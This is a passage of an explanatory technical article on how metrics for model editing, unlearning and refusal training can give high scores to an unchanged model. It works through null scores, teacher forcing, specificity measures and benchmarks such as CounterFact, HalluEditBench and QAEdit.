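# How evaluation metrics can score high when an intervention changes nothing

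## What the metrics measure and what an unchanged model scores

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers usually change a model after its main training to correct outdated facts, remove material it should never have learned, or train it to decline dangerous requests. Any deliberate change of this kind is an intervention. Researchers judge interventions with metrics, most of which are percentages computed from the model's answers to a set of test prompts. An unchanged model can score well on many of these metrics, occasionally better than one that has been changed.

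Fact editing, which most papers call model editing, aims to replace a single piece of knowledge. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still favours Theresa May as the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" After the edit, the model should answer Boris Johnson to both that question and "Who is the UK PM?", and its answer to a question about Messi's team should not change.

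Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, the forget set, while keeping the influence of other data, the retain set. For example, a man might want a model to stop reciting his home address, which appeared in its training text. The model should forget the address but keep what it knows about his town. Developers could train a new model without the forget set, which *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes as "exact" unlearning. Evaluators use such a model, the retain model, as a reference, but training from scratch takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Methods that need less computation only approximate the result, so evaluators have to check how well they work. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts these checks into unlearning effectiveness (whether the model still leaks the material) and model utility (whether it still works normally on everything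 else).

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. For example, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, but it should still explain which ones are unsafe to store together. Evaluators count refusals of harmful prompts, which they want to be high, and refusals of harmless prompts, called over-refusals, which they want to be low.

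### The standard formulas

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out definitions for fact editing that later work, such as *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), still uses. Write $f(x)$ for the untouched model's answer to a prompt $x$, and $f'(x)$ for the edited model's answer. Each edit consists of a prompt $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e$. Then:

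$$\text{Reliability} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f'(x_e) = y_e\}$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in N(x_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y_e\}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O(x_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = f(x)\}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise. $N(x_e)$ contains rephrased versions of the edited prompt, and $O(x_e)$ contains prompts unrelated to it. So reliability is the share of edited prompts that now get the new answer, generalization is the share of rephrasings that do, and specificity, or locality, is the share of unrelated prompts whose answer has not changed.

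The names need some care. Reliability here has nothing to do with getting the same result twice. "Edit success", in its broadest sense, is the share of test prompts on which the edited model gives or prefers the new answer, and many papers speak of efficacy when they test the edited prompts alone. But Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced an editor named MEND, compute edit success over the edited prompt and its rephrasings in one pool:

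$$\text{Edit success} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in N(x_e)\, \cup\, \{x_e\}}\ \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y_e\}$$

An editor that fixes the exact prompt but fails on its only rephrasing scores 50% on this formula, whereas the separate formulas give it 100% for reliability and 0% for generalization. *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "reliability" to cover both efficacy and generalization. Two papers that both report a reliability of 90 may therefore have averaged over different sets of prompts.

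*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compares three rules for deciding whether a model "gives" an answer. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks whether it would have picked each next one, so three right tokens out of four score 0.75. Under the second rule, the model writes freely and the evaluator looks for the answer anywhere in the text. Under the third, the evaluator only checks which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability. CounterFact, a benchmark built from deliberately false facts, uses the third rule. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. For this edit, efficacy counts the cases where the edited model assigns Rome a higher probability than Paris, and the neighbourhood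 score checks that the model still places the Louvre in Paris.

A test of whether a model ranks one answer above another is much easier to pass than a test of whether it gives that answer. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, scored an unedited GPT-2 XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on CounterFact's edited prompts. The false answer was never the model's most likely next token (0.00%), but the model gave it a higher probability than the true answer in 21.67% of cases.

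If an intervention has no effect, then $f' = f$. Specificity is then 1 for any model, because no answer changes, and reliability is the share of edited prompts that the model already answered as wanted. That share should be zero, since Yao and colleagues define an edit by the condition $f(x_e) \neq y_e$, meaning that the model did not give the wanted answer beforehand. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same condition in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*. Datasets do not always satisfy it. Pohl and colleagues point out that on zsRE, a question-answering dataset used in many editing papers, unedited models often already score the target answers highly.

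### An edit that does nothing

Suppose a researcher has 100 edit prompts, and the model already answers 40 of them as wanted. She also has 100 unrelated prompts to check for side effects. She runs an editor that, because of a bug, changes nothing. Edit success is 40%, because those 40 prompts still get the wanted answer. Specificity is 100%, because no unrelated answer has changed. If her headline figure is the average of the two, the broken editor scores 70%.

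These are null scores, the scores an unchanged model gets on metrics meant to judge the intervention. The headroom is the distance from the null score to the best possible score, here 60 points for edit success, 0 for specificity and 30 for the average. An intervention can't improve a score by more than the headroom, so some evaluators report normalised gain, which is the improvement over the null score divided by the headroom.

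Specificity in this example starts at its maximum and can only fall, which is fine as long as everyone reads it as a check for damage. But a metric meant to measure improvement has a problem if it starts near its maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. If the model had already answered 97 of the 100 edit prompts as wanted, an excellent editor and a mediocre one would both have scored between 97 and 100, and the test could hardly have distinguished them.

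A floor effect is the same thing at the other end of the scale. Suppose the 100 edit prompts are instead four-option questions on a subject the researcher wants the model to forget, and the model gets 27 right before she starts. Guessing yields 25 on average, so a method that erased the subject completely would lower the expected score by two points. That is smaller than the variation from chance, which moves a guesser's score on 100 such questions by about four points in either direction.

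Other invented outcomes for the original 200 prompts show how little the average reveals.

| What the edit did | Edit success | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Worked in part, with damage | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Worked fully, with heavy damage | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Worked almost fully, with little damage | 98 | 96 | 97 |

The broken editor gets the same average as an editor that changed half of the 60 answers it was supposed to change and spoiled 30 others. It also gets a higher average than an editor that made every required edit.

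Pohl and colleagues ran four editors on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the wider consequences of an edit, and the unedited model outscored all of them. They counted a test case as correct if the generated text contained an accepted answer. The unedited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, scored 0.543. The best editor scored 0.537, and the other three scored between 0.475 and 0.500. RippleEdits includes questions about knowledge that the model should keep, and the unedited model answers all of these correctly by design, which probably explains a good part of its lead.

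### Four sources of a high null score

An untouched model can score well for four different reasons, and a single benchmark can combine several of them.

One reason an unchanged model can score high is that the metric rewards sameness. Specificity does so by definition, and rightly, but a high value is not evidence that an editor is good. Yao and colleagues tested an early editor, KE, on a model with three billion parameters. Its locality, or specificity, on zsRE was 96.43, among the better results in their comparison, but its reliability was only 3.00. KE had left the rest of the model alone largely because it had done very little. Some unlearning metrics also reward sameness. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a language model acting as judge rates the unlearned model's responses against the original's. The original has a win rate of 0.5 by definition, and 0.5 is also the ideal result because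 nobody expects unlearning to improve the writing.

The wanted behaviour may also have been there from the start, as with the 40 prompts in the invented example. Refusal training is prone to this problem. If a model already declines 95 of 100 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 95% after training is no evidence that the training had any effect. Sometimes the design of a dataset guarantees a high null score. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues edited a fact-checking model, which labels claims true or false, and chose each target label at random with equal probability. An untouched model would match about half of those labels by chance. One fine-tuning method (further training on the example to be corrected) reached an edit success of 0.64, which is only about 0.14 above that null score.

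In unlearning, the usual problem is that the model never had the unwanted behaviour. For its experiments with image classifiers, *OFMU* (2025) reports an unlearning accuracy equal to one minus the accuracy on the forget set after unlearning. A classifier that had never learned to recognise those images would score very high on this measure without any unlearning. The same paper also uses a score computed as the fall in accuracy or likelihood on the forget set. An unchanged model scores zero on this measure, however poorly it performs on that set, because the score compares performance before and after unlearning.

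Finally, the test may be too weak to detect a difference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the editor ROME and the CounterFact benchmark, measured specificity on zsRE as accuracy on one unrelated fact per edit. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2, and after edits by seven methods the score was between 23.2 and 24.9. The paper calls this score "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because the unrelated facts come from a very large space of possible facts and damage mostly affects subjects close to the edited one. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test those close subjects. Plain fine-tuning lowered the same model's score on them from 78.1 to 40.4, but lowered its zsRE score by only one point. The two datasets use different edits and scoring rules, so the results are not directly comparable, but the choice of test prompts probably explains most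 of the gap.

Other tests have the same weakness. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) checked for side effects with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, and the worst editor scored only 1.17% below the untouched model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that the common specificity metrics are too insensitive to tell editing methods apart. Low sensitivity can also raise a score. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes forget quality as the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with the retain model, and this value tends to be high when the test has too little data to find a difference.

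An edit that changes nothing scores well on both a weak test and a metric that rewards sameness, so the two are easy to confuse. Scoring a badly damaged model can separate them, because a sound specificity metric would drop sharply while the zsRE version might barely move.

### Interventions that work and do harm

All four problems concern interventions that may have had no effect. An intervention can also do what its developers wanted but damage the model, which calls for a different diagnosis even when the headline score is just as poor. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a version of MEND trained on CounterFact achieved an efficacy of 100.0 on GPT-2 XL. Its neighbourhood score was 5.5, against 78.1 for the untouched model, because after an edit gave one subject a new property, the model assigned that property to nearly every similar subject. The paper's combined score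 for this editor is 14.9, about half the untouched model's 30.5.

Damage can also build up gradually. Xu and colleagues applied successive edits to GPT-2 XL and measured the L1 norm of the edited weight matrix (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). By the end of the sequence, the norm had grown by 317% under ROME and by 61% under MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once. They link this growth to a decline in the model's general abilities on tasks such as summarization and question answering.

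A combined score below the untouched model's can therefore mean either that the editor did almost nothing or that it made every edit but damaged the surrounding knowledge. Comparing the separate scores with the untouched model's shows which happened. An editor that did almost nothing scores about the same as the untouched model on both the edited and the unrelated prompts, while one that damaged other knowledge while making the edits scores differently on both.

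## Comparing edit success with the model before the edit

On several popular datasets, a model already has a substantial edit-success score before it is edited. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored Llama2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on three of these datasets before and after editing it with five methods. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

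| Model | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 47.40 | 37.49 | 61.35 |
| Edited with FT-L | 56.30 | 53.82 | 66.70 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 97.10 | 95.86 | 94.68 |
| Edited with ROME | 97.37 | 96.86 | 95.91 |
| Edited with FT-M | 100.00 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Edited with LoRA | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune a single layer of the model, but they train on the new answer differently, and FT-L also limits how much the weights can change. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices.

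FT-L gets its highest score, 66.70, on WikiBio, but the model already scored 61.35 there before the edit, so the gain is only 5.35 points. Its lowest score, 53.82, is on zsRE, where it gains the most, 16.33 points. Ranking the three datasets by FT-L's score gives the reverse of ranking them by its gain. Without the scores from before the edit, the methods also look closer together than they are. On WikiBio, ROME's score is less than one and a half times FT-L's, but its gain is more than six times as large.

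Huang and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers built these datasets: nobody checked that the model was wrong before editing it.

### False targets and true ones

Unedited models usually score low on CounterFact because its target answers are false. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, describe it as 21,919 nonfactual statements to which models initially give low probabilities. One item changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that has learned the fact answers "French", and a model that has no information about her is not especially likely to answer "English", so both usually fail before the edit.

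zsRE, as editing papers commonly use it, asks for real answers, and a model that has read a lot of text knows some of them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports a pre-edit efficacy of 38.1 on zsRE and 7.6 on CounterFact. But descriptions of zsRE conflict. Huang and colleagues treat it as a set of questions with correct answers, whereas Yang and colleagues describe its entries as counterfactual statements. Researchers may be working with different versions, so it is safer to look at the actual targets than to rely on the dataset's name.

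Even with a false target, the null score can be above zero. As the earlier GPT-2 XL example showed, an unedited model can rank the false answer above the true one in a fifth of cases without ever giving the false answer.

Testing editors on false facts keeps the null score low, but most developers don't want an editor to replace true facts with false ones. Yang and colleagues scored several editors on three models by letting each edited model answer freely. Average reliability was 55.7% on CounterFact, 43.8% on zsRE and 38.9% on real questions that each model had previously got wrong. CounterFact's answers tend to be short, which probably explains some of the difference, but success at planting false facts may still overstate how well an editor corrects real errors.

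### Testing on verified errors

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, that uses real answers but starts from a null score of zero. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 26 topics such as countries and brands. They then removed facts with several valid answers, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada, because a mismatch with the listed answer wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

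They turned the remaining facts into questions, put them to three models and kept a separate list of the questions each model got wrong. This produced 12,619 errors for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B. They sampled about 2,000 from each list for the efficacy test, which asks the same questions again. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation from their answers, so an unedited model should get every question wrong again.

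The editing methods did much worse on these questions. FT-M, which had scored nearly 100% on all three older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, and MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. ICE and GRACE, which leave the model's weights unchanged, did best. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE stores edits in a separate table and looks them up as the model runs.

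The old datasets' high null scores can't explain FT-M's fall, though. Its score of 100% means that it also passed every question the untouched model had failed, so removing the questions the model already knew would have left its score at 100%. The new facts may be harder to edit, or the scoring may be stricter. A high null score most inflates the results of a weak editor such as FT-L.

A model that scores zero on the edited prompt before the edit can still answer some related questions correctly. Huang and colleagues also tested rephrasings, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, questions that reverse the fact and questions that build on it, and the unedited models got some of each type right. For example, Llama3-8B wrongly gave "Vincenzo" as the founder of Fiat, when the answer was Giovanni Agnelli. One follow-up question asks for the founder's nationality, and a model that names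 the wrong Italian can still correctly answer "Italian". Another explanation, suggested in the paper, is that models may have memorised the answers to some of these follow-up questions.

GRACE had the highest efficacy overall, but its scores on every type of generalization question were lower than the model's scores before the edit. Most of the other editors improved generalization only slightly or made it worse, and ICE was the exception.

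### How teacher forcing gives credit for wrong answers

Teacher forcing can raise a null score even when the model doesn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?", whose correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". If we treat each word as one token, the evaluator feeds the model the correct word after each prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.

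| Step | Answer so far, as the model sees it | Model's next word | Correct word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC | No |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | Yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | No |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | Yes |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | Yes |

Three of the five words match, so the model scores 60%. When it writes freely, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. During scoring, it also named the wrong person at the first step, but the evaluator then gave it "Toby", the start of the right name, and it only had to add "Gad".

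This procedure can give credit to a model that has not been edited. Suppose the correct answer is "University of Oxford" and an unedited model answers "University of Cambridge". The model gets the first two words right, so it scores 67% despite getting the fact wrong. It would score the same if the dataset's target were a false answer such as "University of Bristol", so even counterfactual targets can have a substantial null score under this rule.

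If an untouched model knows a share $k$ of the answers and gets an average share $c$ of the tokens right on the others, its score is

$$\text{null score} = k + (1-k)\,c$$

Suppose a model knows 10 answers out of 100 and gets 30% of the tokens right on the other 90. It would score 37%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to Llama2-7B's 37.49 on zsRE. Yang and colleagues list the HalluEditBench study among those that inherited teacher forcing from older evaluation code. If the study used teacher forcing when it compared the older datasets, the pre-edit row probably overstates how many answers the model knew.

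The test on verified errors may have used stricter scoring, since partial credit would almost certainly have lifted the unedited models above the reported 0%. If the scoring rule did change between the two tests, that would explain some of FT-M's fall from 100% to about 60%.

### From 96.8% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues investigated how much of the reported success of model editing depends on such scoring rules. They assembled QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on the questions it had failed before editing. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits couldn't build up.

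Llama-2-7b-chat answered about 34% of the full set correctly before any edit, and removing those questions left 12,715. An editor that did nothing would therefore have scored about 34% on the full set and zero on the remaining questions. Six real editors averaged 38.5% on those remaining questions. The 34% and 38.5% would look like similar results if they were reported without the score for doing nothing on each set.

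The same six editors, on the same model and questions, averaged 96.8% under the older scoring protocol. The two protocols differ in four ways:

- The older protocol tests the model with the exact prompt used for the edit. The new one, called WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), adds a short instruction, "Please answer the question".
- The older protocol uses teacher forcing, while under WILD the model continues from its own words.
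- The older protocol cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. WILD lets the model continue until it produces a stopping signal, such as a full stop or a new line.
- The older protocol gives partial credit for each matching token. Under WILD, another language model judges the whole answer right or wrong.

To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one setting at a time. Adding the instruction lowered the average score of five editors by 16.6 points, mostly because GRACE fell from 99.8% to 41.2%. The effects of the other three changes depended heavily on whether the instruction was included. The table shows the average fall across the five editors, in percentage points.

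| Change in scoring | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Replace teacher forcing with free writing | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| Replace partial credit with a judge | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Stop cutting off the output | 60.9 | 20.0 |

Teacher forcing is the most severe fault according to the paper's abstract, but in these experiments the score falls most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. The two claims are partly compatible, because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output, which the abstract includes in the same fault. With the instruction, removing teacher forcing and letting the model finish each lower the score by about the same amount. Without the instruction, the edited models nearly always began with the right words and then often went wrong. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another,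 asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating the right name.

Counting the second answer as a failure is debatable, because a user could still learn the name from it. So some of the fall probably occurs because the model doesn't stop, not because it failed to learn the fact. An unedited model might ramble in the same way, particularly one without chat training.

### Which faults raise the null score

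Yang and colleagues' comparisons don't include scores for an unedited model, so we have to infer each fault's effect on that model's score from how the scoring works.

Partial credit raises the null score because a wrong answer often shares some words with the right one. Teacher forcing increases that credit by replacing each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. Without partial credit, teacher forcing would not change which answers pass, provided that the evaluator required every token to match up to the length of the target and the model always picked its most likely next token. A model that passed under teacher forcing would have predicted every correct token itself, so it would generate the same tokens without teacher forcing.

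Cutting off the output barely raises an unedited model's score on facts it doesn't know, since a shorter wrong answer is usually still wrong. It can raise the null score on facts the model does know, by hiding whatever the model would have written next. But it mostly raises the scores of edits that did change the model. An editor can train a model to begin with the new answer without teaching it to stop there, and the cut-off hides that failure. Without the instruction, FT-M scored 100% when the output was cut off and 20.2% when it wasn't.

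Testing with the same prompt as the edit inflates only the edited model's score, because the unedited model never trained on that prompt. The lack of a task instruction may even lower the unedited model's score slightly, since Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually improve the original Llama-3-8b's results.

Subtracting the pre-edit score corrects for the credit that an unedited model gets from teacher forcing and partial matches, but it doesn't show whether an edit works for only one wording or whether the model contradicts itself a few words later. Detecting those problems requires a more realistic test.

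When the null score is zero, edit success may be too close to its floor to distinguish an editor that had almost no effect from one that wrecked the model. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in succession to Llama-2-7b-chat. Under WILD, GRACE ended with a reliability of 1.5% and MEND with 0%, so both looked like editors that had done nothing. But GRACE had preserved all the unrelated answers in the test, while MEND had preserved none.

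### Recent work without pre-edit scores

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applies the same editors to moral judgments, using more than 1,200 edits that replace a conventional judgment with an unusual one. For example, one edit is meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" rather than "dishonesty". On GPT-2 XL, ROME and LoRA both reached a reliability of 1.00, and plain fine-tuning reached 0.63. The results don't include matching scores for the unedited model on either the edited prompts or the paraphrases.

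Ripa and Davies checked whether the new judgments were new to the model. They subtracted the probability of the new judgment from that of the old one, and treated a positive difference as a sign that the edit was novel. The difference was clearly positive for edits based on utilitarianism, small for those based on duties and rules, and close to zero for those based on care or virtue. A difference near zero is hard to interpret because the model may give both words a very low probability, in which case the null score is low, or give both a fairly high one.

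The missing pre-edit scores probably matter little for a reliability of 1.00, because the targets are deliberately odd. They matter more for the low paraphrase scores. When Ripa and Davies reworded the action, fine-tuning scored 0.16 and ROME 0.27, and the unedited model might have earned some of that through partial credit, which their figures suggest they gave. On the care-ethics edits, fine-tuning has a mean reliability of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which would have been about 0.43 if every edit had scored either 0 or 1.

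The missing comparison with the unedited model is more serious in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), which tests whether edited models understand the sentences they complete. Liu, Xu and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. On a version of CounterFact, MEMIT succeeded 98.2% of the time with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they added "not" to the test prompts, the edited model still gave the target in 69.4% of cases. They conclude that the edit probably links a name to an answer regardless of the words in between.

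That may be right, but their main results don't show how the unedited model completed the negated prompts. Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue isn't English, so the unedited model could reasonably finish "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". If it did this in 10% of cases, the edit would be responsible for most of the 69.4%, but if it did so in 60%, the result would be much weaker evidence.

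### What to record before an edit

An evaluator should run the complete test on the model before editing it, with the same prompts, instructions, stopping rule and scoring rule she will use afterwards. She needs a separate pre-edit score for each kind of prompt, because HalluEditBench shows that an unedited model can score zero on the question the edit targets and well above zero on a multiple-choice version of it. If she keeps only the questions the model fails, she should also record how many she discarded.

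She should save the full text of each answer as well as its score, so that she can apply a different stopping rule later without repeating the run. Yang and colleagues' results changed drastically with the stopping rule. For tests that compare probabilities, she should save the probabilities of the old and new answers separately, since a difference of zero can come from two large values or two tiny ones.

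The records also need to include results for individual prompts. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 rephrased prompts as wanted before an edit and 60 afterwards. The editor may have fixed 20 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 50 and spoiled 30. Both cases give a gain of 20 points, so distinguishing them requires comparing the edited model with the untouched model on each prompt.

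## Measuring whether an edit left everything else alone

Some evaluators check for side effects by comparing the edited model's answers to unrelated prompts with its answers before the edit. Others compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset. Papers call both measures specificity or locality. An editor that does nothing always scores 100% against the pre-edit answers but can score below 40% against the reference answers.

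### Comparison with the old model

Yao and colleagues' locality formula compares the edited model with the original. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a reliability of 0.87 on CounterFact and a locality of 100.00.

Researchers differ on what counts as an unchanged answer. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the answers before and after the edit to be identical. *HoReN* (2026) gives partial credit. It compares the last N tokens of the original and edited models' outputs, where N is the number of tokens in the reference answer, and calculates the share of positions that match. The reference answer's content does not affect the score, so an untouched model still scores 100%.

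Editors that do change the model can also tie on this kind of metric. Ripa and Davies first used it for their moral edits and got identical scores in every comparison. They replaced it with the average absolute change in a token's probability, which ranged across editors from 0.0 for SERAC to 0.0027 for IKE. These scores differ, but they are all so close to zero that either the editors did no harm or the prompts were unlikely to reveal any. Ripa and Davies describe their prompts as limited.

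### Comparison with a reference answer

Liu and colleagues, in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe three ways of using a reference answer. One of their examples is the question "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the answer "Hugo Weaving". Write $y$ for a reference answer of $m$ tokens, and $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities. Then:

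$$\text{Exact match} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{1}\{f'(x) = y\}$$

$$\text{Token accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_v P'(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\}$$

$$\text{Candidate comparison} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{1}\{P'(y_{\text{old}} \mid x) > P'(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)\}$$

Exact match requires the model to write "Hugo Weaving" and nothing else. Token accuracy uses teacher forcing and gives credit for each matching token. Candidate comparison is CounterFact's neighbourhood score, where $y_{\text{old}}$ is the true answer and $y_{\text{new}}$ is the answer the edit introduced.

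"Neighbourhood score" doesn't always refer to the same metric. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), it measures whether an edit changes the model's predictions about similar subjects. Ripa and Davies use it for their probability differences, where a lower score is better.

None of the three formulas contains $f$, the untouched model's answer, so their scores mix what the model knew beforehand with what the edit changed. On CounterFact's candidate comparison, the untouched GPT-J scores 83.0 and the untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 89.3. On zsRE, the same untouched Llama model scores 38.5 for token accuracy and 0.2 for exact match. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) measures agreement with the untouched model instead of with reference answers, partly because accuracy on reference answers was below 30% in earlier work.

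### How often the model agrees with the reference

To find out how well reference answers represent a model's knowledge, Liu and colleagues had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 specificity prompts from each dataset. GPT-5-nano judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. They then scored the two groups of prompts separately (figures in per cent).

| Dataset | Model's own answer | Share of prompts | Exact match | Token accuracy | Candidate comparison |
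|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agreed | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | – |
| zsRE | Disagreed | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | – |
| CounterFact | Agreed | 51 | 35.7 | – | 97.6 |
| CounterFact | Disagreed | 49 | 0.0 | – | 81.2 |

On zsRE, token accuracy was only three points higher on prompts where the model's own answer agreed with the reference than on the other prompts. If an edit erased all of the facts behind those answers, and token accuracy fell to the level of the other prompts, the overall score would drop by about one point, because the affected prompts are about a third of the total.

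Exact match has the opposite fault, since its scores start too low to fall much. The model started at 0.2% even on answers that GPT-5-nano had accepted, probably because chat models tend to answer in full sentences.

On CounterFact, the model preferred the reference answer to the false one in 81.2% of the cases where it had given a different answer. Giving a different answer doesn't always mean the model didn't know the fact, because some prompts are open-ended. For example, the reference answer for "François Bayrou, a native" is "French", but a model could truthfully continue with the name of his home town, and a judge might mark that as a disagreement.

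### Measuring how far the output moved

Both kinds of metric described so far usually reduce each prompt, or each token, to a pass or a fail. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the two models' probabilities for the next token after the prompt. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $P$ is the untouched model's distribution and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

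$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no maximum. The other measure, top-k overlap, takes the $k$ most likely tokens before the edit, $S_k$, and after it, $S'_k$, and calculates the share that they have in common:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}$$

For example, suppose an edit changes a model's location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the evaluator tests the prompt "The Louvre is in". To keep the arithmetic short, this hypothetical model has only three possible next words.

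| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lyon | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rome | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The candidate comparison shows no damage, because Paris is still more likely than Rome. Top-1 overlap is 100%, because Paris is still the most likely word. But Rome has replaced Lyon as the second most likely word, so top-2 overlap is 50%, and the KL divergence is 0.30 (using natural logarithms).

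An unedited model gets a perfect score on these measures, with a KL divergence of 0 and an overlap of 100%, just as it does on the other comparisons with the old model. These measures are more sensitive to small changes than the others, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the token after the prompt misses changes later in the answer. Top-k overlap also ignores how probable each token is. If the probability a model assigns to "Paris" fell from 0.99 to 0.40, its top-1 overlap would stay at 100% as long as no other token became more probable.

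### Harder prompts in CounterFact+

An earlier paper, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), changed both the prompts and the metric to make specificity tests more sensitive. It reported that an edited model could answer unrelated questions incorrectly when the prompt mentioned the subject of the edit. For example, after a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre in a prompt could lead it to say that Obama was born in Rome.

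The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J still ranked the true answer above the false one.

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
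|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 83 | 63 |
| Edited with FT-L | 79 | 54 |
| Edited with ROME | 79 | 33 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

On the ordinary prompts, all three editors score within four points of the untouched model. On the harder ones, ROME is 30 points below it, MEMIT 23 and FT-L 9. The untouched model also scores 20 points lower on the harder prompts than on the ordinary ones, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Without the untouched model's scores, a reader might attribute all of ROME's 46-point fall to the edit.

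FT-L becomes the most specific of the three editors, but its edits are also weaker. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, FT-L passed 47.9% of the rephrased prompts on GPT-J, compared with 99.1% for ROME. An edit that doesn't work on a rewording of its own prompt may also be less likely to affect other subjects.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence on the CounterFact and CounterFact+ prompts. It rose more than tenfold from CounterFact to CounterFact+ for MEMIT and by about 60% for FT-L. They tested only one edit at a time and had found the weakness by inspecting examples by hand, so they may have missed other side effects.

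### Weakening the protection for other facts

Liu and colleagues tested the metrics by making an editor progressively less careful. They used MEMIT, which adds a change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ and chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

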